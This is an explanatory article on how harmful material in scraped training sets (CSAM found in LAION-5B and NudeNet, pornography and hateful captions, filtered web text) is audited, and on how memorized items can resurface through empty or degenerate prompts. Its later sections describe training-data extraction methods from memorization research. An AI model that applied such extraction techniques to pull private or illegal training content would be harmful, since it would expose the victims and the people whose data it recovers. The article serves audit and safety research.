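# How harmful material in scraped training sets resurfaces through degenerate prompts

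## Scraped data, generative models and prompts that say almost nothing

Generative models are computer programs that produce new text or images after training on very large collections of existing ones. Developers gather much of this training material automatically from the public web, which contains pornography, gore, hate speech, spam and some material that is illegal to possess. They filter out part of this before training, but what they miss can affect what the model later produces. Normally the user's prompt determines the subject of the output, so a request for a soup recipe produces a soup recipe. A degenerate prompt, such as an empty string or a request to restore a photograph that nobody attached, carries almost no information about the output wanted. The model then relies on what it learned in training, and sometimes produces harmful material that nobody requested.

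### How developers build a scraped dataset

A scraped dataset is a training set that software gathers from public web pages, with little or no human review of individual items. Many start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages crawled since 2008, which now releases a new snapshot about once a month.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how web text is collected and filtered for training, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code along with its language models. The team extracted the readable text from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, running to the end of 2024, which gave 252.6 billion documents. A blocklist of web addresses removed known spam and adult sites. Further rules removed documents that were too short or too long, consisted largely of symbols or kept repeating themselves, and a small classifier kept only English.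 That left 38.8 billion documents, about 15% of the original number. Two thirds of these were exact duplicates. After the team removed them, along with near-copies and long repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents remained.

A blocklist matches addresses, so it catches a pornographic site that somebody has already listed but misses the same text on a forum or a new domain. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes another English dataset drawn from Common Crawl, reports that a blacklist of spam and adult domains removed 2.3 billion of 41.4 billion unique documents, or one in eighteen. In the Olmo pipeline, a classifier later sorts the surviving documents into 24 topics, one of which is "Adult Content". The label belongs to a general scheme for sorting web pages, so its presence doesn't show how much adult text got past the blocklist, but the earlier steps don't guarantee that the category is empty.

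The developers then decide how much of each topic to use. For Olmo 3, they gave science and software a larger share than they have on the web, dropped low-quality pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A model trained this way learns the proportions of the mix, which can differ greatly from the web's.

Scraped image datasets pair each picture with its alt text, the short description that web authors put in a page's code for screen readers and search engines. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, built what was then the largest public collection of such pairs. They extracted image addresses and alt text from Common Crawl, downloaded the images, and discarded tiny files and captions of under five characters. Then they ran each pair through CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and sentences into vectors that lie close together when the two match. They dropped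 English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and pairs in other languages below 0.26. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs. The CLIP filter tests only how well the caption matches the picture, so an accurately captioned pornographic image passes more easily than a badly captioned landscape.

The team ran separate classifiers for sexual and otherwise inappropriate content, and flagged 3% of the images as not safe for work. It left these images in the dataset with tags so that users could decide for themselves, and tried to remove only illegal content. It also advised against using the dataset in deployed products without carefully studying the resulting models. Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, was trained on subsets of the dataset.

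LAION published a list of links to images, not the images themselves. Each entry holds an image's web address, caption, dimensions and classifier scores, and anyone training on the collection has to download the images from their hosts. LAION can correct its list, but not the copies others have already downloaded. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion image-caption pairs, after links to suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) were found in the original.

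### How a model turns data into output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of items. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next one. The product of these gives the probability of a whole text *x* of *T* tokens:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the texts in the dataset as probable as possible. To generate text, the software draws a first token at random according to the model's probabilities, then a second given the first, and so on.

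*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that, under this training objective, the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) would be infinite if the model gave any training text a probability of zero. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving every page in the dataset some positive probability, however vile the page. The paper also notes that the objective puts no direct penalty on texts outside the dataset, which is why a model can write new ones.

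A prompt enters the formula as the opening tokens. With a prompt in place the model draws from plausible continuations of it, and with none it draws from *p(x)* itself, the whole mix. Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. Let *u* be the unsafe share, the fraction of training items that a stated classifier or policy marks as harmful, and let *c* be the prompt. For a model that had fitted its data perfectly,

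$$p(\text{harmful} \mid c) = u \cdot \frac{p(c \mid \text{harmful})}{p(c)}$$

The opening line of a soup recipe is much rarer in harmful documents than in documents generally, so the ratio of those two frequencies is close to zero and harmful continuations hardly occur. For an empty prompt the ratio is exactly 1, so the chance of a harmful text is *u*, the harmful share of the training data. If *u* were 1% (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), a hundred empty prompts would yield at least one harmful text with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Actual rates may differ from this baseline because real models fit their data imperfectly and most chat services exclude the least likely tokens before sampling.

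Diffusion models are a common kind of image generator. In training, developers add random noise to real images in many small steps, and a network learns to undo one step at a time. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided at each step by a caption.

### Base models, aligned models and the chat template

A base model has learned only to predict its data. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, as many web pages do. An aligned model is one that its developer has tuned further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Olmo 3's base model went through pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then two much shorter stages. Its developers then tuned it with example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The two categories are not fully separate, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately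 included some instruction data in the later part of base training.

Tuning shifts probabilities and does not delete anything. In the formulation that Aboulalaâ sets out, the developer maximizes a reward *r* for good answers and subtracts a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best possible solution has the form

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

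where *x* is the prompt and *y* the answer. The exponential is never zero. Suppose a harmful answer earns a reward 5β below that of a refusal. Tuning then makes it about 150 times less likely, relative to the refusal, than it was at the start, and it remains possible.

Developers also do this tuning with a chat template, a set of fixed markers around a user's message that cue an aligned model to answer as an assistant. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) removed the template from sixteen aligned models and gave them short prompts with no topic. With the template, the models tended to respond to a prompt such as "Let's think step by step." with a short question about what the user had in mind, but without it they mostly continued writing, as a base model would. In a side experiment, Kwon and Zou collected fifty metaphors about time from each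 of fourteen models. The templated answers mostly described time as a river or a weaver, while the untemplated ones also included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows.

If an aligned model produces harmful output when prompted without its chat template, that is good evidence of what the model can still produce. It is much weaker evidence of what users of a chat product would see, because the product normally adds the template before the message reaches the model.

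### What counts as a degenerate prompt

Degenerate prompts come in four kinds:

- Empty or near-empty text, such as an empty string, a lone punctuation mark, or an opener like "Actually," that could begin a text about anything.
- One token repeated many times. The prompt may be long, but after the first few repeats the rest adds nothing about the output wanted.
- A glitch token, meaning a vocabulary item that the model rarely or never saw in training. Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, sometimes from a different sample of text, so an item can have its place in the vocabulary and next to no occurrences in the training data.
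- An image request with no subject. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, described what both products made of a request to restore a photo when the user had attached none.

Degenerate prompts work in different ways. An empty prompt is the Bayes case above, where nothing shifts the model away from the overall mix of its training data. A repeated word or a glitch token is a context that rarely appears in that data. Aboulalaâ shows that the training loss weights each context by its frequency in the data, so a context that never occurs contributes nothing to the loss, and training places no direct constraint on what follows it. The output may or may not resemble the overall mix.

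Prompts also vary in how empty they are, since two or three words without a topic still suggest a genre. Kwon and Zou found that openers in the style of "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology than their other prompts did, while bare punctuation led mainly to mathematics and programming.

Two phrases similar to "degenerate prompt" mean other things. Degenerate text is repetitive, incoherent output. Kwon and Zou count an output as containing degenerate text when a string of at least ten characters occurs at least five times in a row and the repeats make up at least 5% of the output. By that test, only 6.8% of the outputs from their near-empty prompts contained any, so a degenerate prompt usually produces ordinary prose or code. "Inappropriate degeneration", a phrase from papers on image safety, is the tendency of image generators to produce nudity, violence and other offensive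 content. The prompts in those papers often have a definite subject.

### Three readings of an output nobody asked for

When a nearly empty prompt produces vile material, the model may have reproduced a training item nearly word for word or pixel for pixel. It may instead have produced a new item from its learned distribution, the patterns and proportions it took from its data, in which case no single source exists. Or the prompt may have contained a hint that the model built a fabrication around. For example, a request to restore a photograph suggests an old, damaged picture, probably of people, even when no picture is attached.

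The remedy depends on the kind of output. Deleting one training item, or its duplicates, can prevent a copy, but it does little to prevent a new sample, which depends on how much similar material the dataset holds. A fabrication may arise without a close counterpart in the data, so a developer might do better to make the system ask for the missing attachment.

The direct test for a copy is to search the training data for it, though the result depends on how long and how exact a match the searcher requires. Without access to the data, investigators can look for indirect signs, such as the same unusual passage appearing in many independent runs, or a specific detail, like a working web address, that a model would be unlikely to produce by chance. New samples should vary from run to run, and over many runs the rate of harmful ones should roughly track the unsafe share of the training data, minus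 any reduction from tuning. To test for a fabrication, investigators can change the hint in the prompt and hold everything else fixed. If "restore this photo" produces damaged faces and "restore this map" produces torn maps, the wording is steering the output.

In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) searched the entire training sets of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models with public training data, for passages resembling the models' outputs. They started the base versions from an empty string, retrieved the 100 passages closest to each output in meaning as well as wording, and scored the best match. They then divided by the typical score of human writing from outside the training set, so a score of 1 means the output is as close to the data as new human text. Unprompted outputs scored higher than continuations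 of a long human-written passage. But the unprompted scores fell as the length of text compared grew from 50 to 500 tokens, with one exception among the tuned SmolLM2 models at the greatest lengths. Recited text would have stayed close to its source for as long as the recitation lasted, so the pattern looks more like newly generated text that reuses familiar phrases. However, the scores are medians, which would hide a verbatim copy in one output out of a hundred. The largest model also had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the results don't settle the question for commercial systems.

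For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can run such a search. Among their untemplated outputs, Kwon and Zou found one from a DeepSeek model that looked like a stored chat record, with a math question labeled as coming from a human and a solution labeled as coming from GPT. The output alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek trained on that record and the model copied it, or the model made up both the exchange and the labels.

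## What audits have found in scraped datasets

Auditors search a training set for a particular kind of material and measure how much of it is there. LAION-5B has 5.85 billion entries, which would take about 185 years to view at one per second, so auditors use software for nearly all of the search. For common material such as pornography, they can run a classifier on a random sample and use the fraction it flags to estimate the unsafe share. Illegal images are too rare for this method. A random sample of a million entries from LAION-5B would probably contain none of the illegal images that auditors later found there. Auditors have to search for such files specifically, and they report a count instead of a percentage.

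### Hunting for illegal images

The best-known audit is Thiel (2023), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. David Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of online platforms. He described the work step by step in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. It began around September 2023, when an outside party who suspected that LAION-5B contained illegal images, and had failed to get anyone to act, came to the observatory. None of the images in that first sample matched a known file, but the team then considered how to check the dataset properly.

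The team could not check the images by eye because, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, most US institutions are not allowed to view CSAM even to verify it. The team relied on hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, is completely different if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash is based on how the picture looks, so it can find altered copies, such as resized or recompressed ones, but it occasionally produces a false match. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, uses perceptual hashes. The team sent it image URLs, and PhotoDNA fetched and checked the files, so the team didn't have to download them.

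By default, PhotoDNA takes about five requests a second, so checking all of LAION-5B would take 37 years. Thiel therefore began with the entries most likely to be illegal, which he selected by keywords and by the unsafe-content scores from LAION's own classifier. This selection alone makes his result a lower bound, because illegal images that the classifier had scored as safe were never checked. Most of what he found had an unsafe score above 90%, but that is partly because he used the score to choose what to check. LAION (2024) later compared its whole collection, regardless of score, with lists of known files, and most of the matches again scored very high. Thiel's selection may therefore have missed little of the known material, although some of LAION's matches came from a list that he had supplied.

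PhotoDNA recognizes only files already found and entered in a database, so it misses new material. It also has to fetch each image, and about 30% of the links the team checked were dead. Thiel expected links to abuse material to stop working sooner than most. A developer who downloaded the images in 2022 may have trained a model on files that nobody could check by the end of 2023.

The team sent its matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity legally permitted to view such files. Staff there removed false matches and set aside images in which they couldn't judge the subject's age. This lowered the confirmed count further, even though some of the images set aside may well be illegal.

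Thiel could use confirmed matches to look for similar images. Every image in LAION-5B has a CLIP vector, and a k-nearest-neighbor search retrieves the *k* images whose vectors lie closest to a given one. These images tend to be similar in theme more than in looks, so a false match among the starting images, such as Thiel's example of a photo of a toaster, would send the search in the wrong direction. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the figures for one segment of the LAION-5B images with non-English captions. The first pass produced 27 PhotoDNA matches. A search for their neighbors returned 2,773 more images, of which 1,954 were still online, and 88 of those also matched. That is one in 22, a far better yield than random checking could give. But the search cannot start in a region of the collection where no match has been confirmed.

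Two more tools covered some of what PhotoDNA could not. The team used a classifier from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-safety software, to estimate whether unfamiliar images showed abuse, and passed the highest-scoring images to the Canadian centre. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of such material, gave the team access to a list of cryptographic hashes, which the team compared with those already in LAION's metadata. That comparison works on dead links because it needs no download, but it misses any copy that somebody has cropped or saved again.

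### What the search of LAION-5B turned up

404 Media, whose reporters saw the report before publication, wrote in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* that Thiel's team found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside bodies had confirmed 1,008. An article in Tech Policy Press puts the confirmed count at 1,679 or more. Stanford's repository lists changes to the report's entry up to April 2024, so the higher number may come from a later revision. Some of the matches came from mainstream websites, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, and a blocklist of known bad addresses would not have excluded those.

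According to another article in the AI Incident Database, the researchers called their count "a significant undercount". Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was at least 30% higher because of the dead links alone, and that his gut feeling was two to five times what the team had found. The 30% follows from the method, but the larger figure is only an informed guess.

It is harder to say whether those images changed what Stable Diffusion can do. Thiel wrote in the report, as quoted by 404 Media, that the images do not necessarily have a drastic influence beyond the model's ability to combine the concepts of children and sexual activity, but that their presence "likely does still exert influence". A generator that has learned from legal pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two, and Thiel told Hendrix that the early Stable Diffusion models had learned from both.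 Removing every illegal file would therefore leave that ability in place. Measuring what the illegal files add would require training two generators that are otherwise identical, one of them deliberately on illegal images.

Repetition is a more definite worry, because the more often an image occurs in the training data, the more likely a model is to produce something close to it. The 88 further matches in the segment that MediaPost describes came from 43 distinct images, some of which appeared up to eight times. Fortune (2023) also reported the Stanford group's concern that the repeated images reinforce the abuse of real victims.

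The share of unsafe images in a dataset gives a baseline for the chance that an empty prompt will produce one. In LAION-5B, suspected CSAM makes up about one image in 1.8 million, or one in 360,000 if the true number is five times higher. Images that LAION tagged as not safe for work make up about one in 33. On these figures, an image generator given an empty prompt is far more likely to produce ordinary pornography than anything resembling the CSAM Thiel was looking for, unless it has memorized one of the repeated images.

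### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before the report's publication date. It later complained that Bloomberg had told it of the findings only a day before the report came out, though Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the affected organization first, so it can act before the news spreads.

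Cleaning the collection was difficult because the old version was already in circulation. Thiel explained to Hendrix that public datasets sit in repositories that record every change. If LAION deleted only the few thousand illegal links, anyone could compare the two versions and get a directory of abuse material. So when LAION released Re-LAION-5B in August 2024, it also deleted tens of millions of other entries. Anyone holding the old dataset can compare it with the new one and remove everything that is missing, without learning which links were illegal.

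To find links to illegal images, LAION used image fingerprints it had computed in early 2023 to guard against tampering. It compared them with 14 million hashes from the Canadian centre, 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and a further list from Thiel. The Canadian list produced 1,129 matches, the British one 18 and Thiel's 1,714. Many of these overlapped, and LAION removed 2,236 links in all. Such counts depend heavily on the list used, as the Canadian list was about six times as long as the British one but produced about sixty times as many matches.

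LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and says that this refutes claims of many thousands. It argues that many of the matched links must be dead because child-protection groups work to get known material taken offline. The figure is a reasonable upper bound on how many files on those lists a person could still have reached in 2024, but not on how much CSAM the dataset contained. LAION matched only exact fingerprints, which miss altered copies, and no list includes material that nobody has identified. Thiel's suspected count was already about a thousand higher. It also doesn't matter that the links are dead now if a model was trained before they died.

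Thiel praised the cleaned version but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. At about the same time, Runway removed an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images. The model had remained easy to get for eight months after the dataset behind it became unavailable.

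### Slurs, pornography and hateful captions

Other audits looked for material that is legal in most places and far more common. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane examined Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million thumbnails. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built it years earlier by running web searches for a long list of nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English. The nouns included racist and misogynist slurs, so thousands of pictures were labeled with slurs. Reading the label list was enough to find this. MIT withdrew the dataset that summer and asked people to delete their copies. It said the images, at 32 by 32 pixels, were too small for people to check by eye.

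The next year the same two researchers, with Emmanuel Kahembwe, examined LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B. They typed words into a search tool for the dataset, and harmless words for women returned results that included pornography. Because the tool returns the closest matches to a query, these results show that the dataset contains such material and ties it to those words, but they don't show what share of the dataset is unsafe.

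To estimate how common hateful captions are, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, sampled 100,000 entries from each of the 160 files that make up LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. This gave them 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. They ran the captions through pysentimiento, an open-source toolkit with a model trained to detect misogyny and racism, which scores each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flagged 0.298% of the captions from LAION-400M (95% confidence interval 0.292 to 0.304) and 0.344% of those from LAION-2B-en (0.341 to 0.347). The intervals do not overlap. At that rate, the whole of LAION-2B-en would contain about eight million such captions.

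Birhane and colleagues conclude that hateful content increased by about 12% with scale, based on comparing the top of the lower interval with the bottom of the higher one. The central estimates differ by about 15%, and the larger dataset was worse at every cut-off they tried. So the difference is real, but size may not be its cause. They note that LAION had relaxed its CLIP filter between the two collections, from a similarity of 0.30 to 0.28, and may also have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl. Comparing two datasets can't separate the effects of size, filtering and source material.

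The rate also depends on what pysentimiento classifies as hateful. A partisan headline about immigrants and government spending in the sample scored 0.90 for hatefulness, close to the score of a caption describing violence in plainly sexual terms. Readers would disagree about whether the headline is hateful or ordinary politics. Birhane and colleagues know of no research on how the toolkit performs on different varieties of English, and they cite earlier work in which hate-speech classifiers flagged tweets in African American English as abusive far more often than other tweets. They recommend repeating the audit with other tools.

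LAION's safety classifier checks only the image, so cleaning a dataset with it leaves many hateful captions in place. The audit found that pysentimiento rated the caption as hateful for about 6% of the images the classifier scored as unsafe, against 0.24% of those it passed. But unsafe images make up only about 3% of the collection, so on these figures more than half of the hateful captions accompany images that the filter lets through. Some of the worst captions, including threats of sexual violence against women, accompanied inoffensive pictures.

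### Audits of web text

Web text has had fewer audits of this kind, although much more of it goes into language models. Alexandra Luccioni and Joseph Viviano (2021) ran several detectors over a 1% sample of one Common Crawl snapshot. Depending on the detector, about 4% to 6% of the pages contained hate speech, and about 2% contained sexually explicit material. The spread between detectors is as large as many of the effects auditors want to measure. These percentages are not comparable with the 0.3% for LAION's captions, because a web page is much longer than a caption and has more room for an offending phrase. They also describe the raw crawl, so a developer who applies blocklists and quality filters will end up with a different share, which may be much lower.

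Jesse Dodge and colleagues (2021) studied C4, an English collection that had already gone through such a filter. Google researchers made it from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, partly by discarding every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the discarded pages by topic and found that only about 31% belonged to largely sexual groups. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. They estimated that the list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 6% of those in the English typical of white Americans. An audit that counts only what remains in a dataset would miss this, because a low unsafe share may mean that the filter worked well or that it also threw out a great deal of harmless writing.

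### Abuse images in a dataset for nudity detectors

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and adult sites, which researchers use to train software that detects nudity. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that it had used image matching and manual review to find nearly 680 images in the collection that it knew or suspected to be abusive or harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims. The centre did not search for material new to it, so this count is also a lower bound.

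That is about one image in a thousand, well over a thousand times the rate of suspected files in LAION-5B. The comparison is rough, since the centre's category is broader than CSAM and its staff could view the images. But a dataset of nude images is more likely to contain abuse material than a general crawl, and a smaller dataset is easier to search thoroughly. The images had been available for download since June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 the classifier. Researchers trying to build tools against explicit content had been handling illegal files without knowing it.

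### What developers of closed models report

All of these datasets were open to outsiders. Birhane and colleagues complain that the papers on Google's image generators Imagen and Parti leave out critical details of the training data, and other developers have disclosed no more. Thiel suspected that other generators had the same problem as Stable Diffusion to varying degrees, but he could examine only Stable Diffusion, whose makers had disclosed their data. The public evidence on closed datasets is mainly what companies report to NCMEC, which runs the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting child sexual exploitation.

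NCMEC received 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division accounted for 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. The reporting form had a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI", which companies ticked for generated images, for users' requests and for real photographs found in training data. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn explains that this led many people to mistake the rise for a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Newspapers cited 485,000 AI-linked reports for the first half of 2025, but 380,000 of them came from Amazon, which said none of those concerned a generated image.

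Amazon scanned data it had collected for training. According to the company's explanation in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg story, it compared files with a database of known abuse material and removed the matches before training. It deliberately set a loose threshold, which its spokesperson said "yields a high percentage of false positives". With perceptual hashes, a looser threshold accepts pictures that resemble a known file less closely, so it catches more altered copies but also more unrelated images.

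The 1.1 million reports therefore can't serve as a lower bound, as Thiel's 1,008 confirmed images can. Nobody outside Amazon knows how many were false matches, how many concerned the same image or how large the scanned collection was. NCMEC couldn't check either, because the reports, it told Pfefferkorn, contained neither the file nor its hash value. It told Bloomberg that the reports were unusable without any information about where the material came from. Amazon replied that it didn't have those details because of how it obtained the data. Since Amazon removed the matches, even a perfect count would describe the data it scraped rather than the data its models learned from.

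Other developers reported much less than Amazon. In Bloomberg's story, an NCMEC official says the rest of the industry together made "a handful of reports" about training data, but NCMEC has since put the number for 2025 at more than 12,000. The overall figures are also unclear, because NCMEC could not determine what part AI had played in more than 200,000 reports, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (November 2026).

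Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan their training data and had found and reported potential CSAM. Meta said it scans too, but would not comment on whether it had found any. Anthropic said it scans and had not reported any from its training data. An empty result could come from cleaner sources, a stricter threshold or a shorter list of known files, and outsiders cannot tell which.

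## How training items are memorized, and what removing duplicates changes

An audit can show that a file is in the training data, but the model may still be unable to reproduce it. Models are far smaller than their datasets. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) quotes Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, as saying the company had squeezed two billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes to make Stable Diffusion. That is one or two bytes per image, and a single uncompressed pixel takes three. The model therefore can't hold copies of more than a tiny fraction of its training images. But training doesn't divide the space evenly, and a model can reproduce a few items almost perfectly, which researchers call memorization.

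### Definitions and a worked example

Lemley and Cooper distinguish memorization, a property of the model, from extraction, the act of getting a memorized item out. A model has memorized a text if it assigns that text, or a set of near-identical versions, far more probability than any alternative. Researchers can't yet determine this by inspecting a model's parameters, so they infer it from outputs. Their tests differ mainly in how much the tester already knows.

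To measure discoverable memorization, a tester needs the training data. The tester splits a passage from it in two, gives the model the first part (the prefix), and checks whether the model continues with exactly the second (the suffix). Each part is often 50 tokens long. Most studies use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time.

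Extractable memorization covers what an outsider can obtain without the dataset. This set is smaller than what can be recovered by prompting with the training data, because most people don't know the fifty tokens that come before a stranger's phone number. How much of it someone finds also depends on their effort. An early attack on OpenAI's GPT-2 recovered about 600 items. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the larger GPT-J, when prompted with its own training data, had memorized at least 1% of the dataset. A degenerate prompt is a particularly hard test of extractability because it contains nothing from the item.

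The greedy test gives a yes or a no, whereas most chat products choose tokens at random and let people try again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore ask how likely an item is to appear at least once in *n* samples. If the model produces the exact suffix with probability *q* on each try, then

$$P(\text{at least one copy in } n \text{ tries}) = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

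In one example, the model's top choice was correct for the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix. The correct token ranked second at the next position, so greedy decoding chose a different token and never returned to the original text. The standard test would record no memorization. But sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produced the whole suffix with a probability of 16.2%. At that rate, the chance of at least one copy is 65% in six tries and more than 90% in fourteen.

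Someone who starts from an empty prompt also needs the model to write the prefix. Suppose, for illustration, that it does so once in a million outputs. Each output then has a 0.162 in a million chance of containing the whole passage. Someone would need about 14 million samples for a 90% chance of seeing it, so a model can have memorized a passage that almost nobody will ever see.

Hayes and colleagues ran the test on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the training data of Pythia, a family of open research models. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the version with 2.8 billion parameters, and unlimited sampling could have extracted up to 9.04%. With fewer than ten tries, the share that a user could be almost certain of obtaining was close to zero. The greedy rate is therefore lower than what a persistent attacker can get, but higher than what most users will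 see. To check whether the extra matches were luck, the team repeated the test with emails that were not in the training data. With 500,000 tries, 0.3% of these had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

### What makes a model memorize an item

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models on passages that appeared between twice and about 900 times in the models' training data, a public text collection called the Pile. The share of passages a model could complete rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of repetitions. It rose the same way with model size, by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase. It also rose with prompt length, and the six-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

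The team weighted its sample towards repeated text, so these percentages are a poor guide to an average page. As a control, the team gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Some passages are easy enough for any model to guess, but most of GPT-Neo's completions came from memory.

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) controlled how often passages were repeated in the training data. They trained models from scratch on 83 billion tokens, mostly educational web pages, and inserted passages from old books between 1 and 128 times, with 500 different passages at each frequency. The table gives the longest continuation, in tokens, that each model reproduced exactly from a 50-token prefix.

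| Times in the training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 |
| 16 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 32 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| 64 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| 128 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Many of these are single passages out of the 500, but at 128 repetitions the largest model reproduced 248 passages for the full 8,000 tokens. Below eight repetitions, no model reproduced even 50 tokens.

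Xu and colleagues also revise the finding that longer prompts recover more memorized text. When the prefix came from the very start of a training passage, short prefixes worked best, especially in the smaller models. When it came from further in, recall fell sharply, and lengthening the prefix only partly restored it. They conclude that models rely heavily on the earliest tokens as a cue. This matters for near-empty prompts because a model given almost no text writes the opening of a document, where its recall is strongest. They also found that when models failed to recall a passage, they often repeated themselves or produced incoherent text. Degenerate text after a strange prompt may therefore result from failed recall, though it has other causes too.

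Extra capacity alone doesn't explain why larger models need fewer repetitions, since it wouldn't make each exposure more effective. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, studied this with 100,000 random strings of zeros and ones, which have no grammar or meaning to learn. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about half a bit to one bit per parameter. Larger models also memorized a string after fewer exposures. Partway through training, the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time, so the models had become better at memorizing in general. After the switch, the largest one-layer model memorized some strings in a single exposure.

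The researchers traced part of the effect to how the network divides the task between its layers. The attention layers, which pass information between positions in a text, learn a reusable way to identify a string, and the feed-forward layers after them store the particular strings. When the researchers put the old feed-forward layers back into a model that had forgotten the first set, some of its recall returned. The models were small, and a string counted as memorized at 90% accuracy. Even so, the result weakens the assumption that an item is safe because a large model was trained on it only once, late in a long run.

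Longer training works much like repetition because each extra pass shows the model every item again. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that beyond a certain number of repetitions, models tend to memorize the data and generalize less well. Yet Olmo 3's training mix deliberately repeats the best pages, up to seven times. That would be just below the level at which exact copying began in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, but larger models may start copying after fewer repetitions.

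The content matters as well. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), simpler and more predictable text is easier to memorize.

### Copies from image generators

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues generated a picture from each of 9,000 captions in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used a copy-detection network, which scores how much two images share, to find the training image closest to each picture. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5, the level at which they saw substantial copying. Often the model had copied only one object or the background. For example, adding the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" to an unrelated prompt produced the same sofa about 20% of the time. The team could search only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, so the true rate was probably higher.

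Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for near-identical copies of whole training images. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images, 175 million in all. Different random noise should give different pictures, so they flagged a caption when at least ten of its 500 pictures were nearly the same. They then compared the flagged pictures with the training images and confirmed 94 copies by pixel distance. Checking by eye brought the total to 109, or about one caption in 3,200, even though they had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies.

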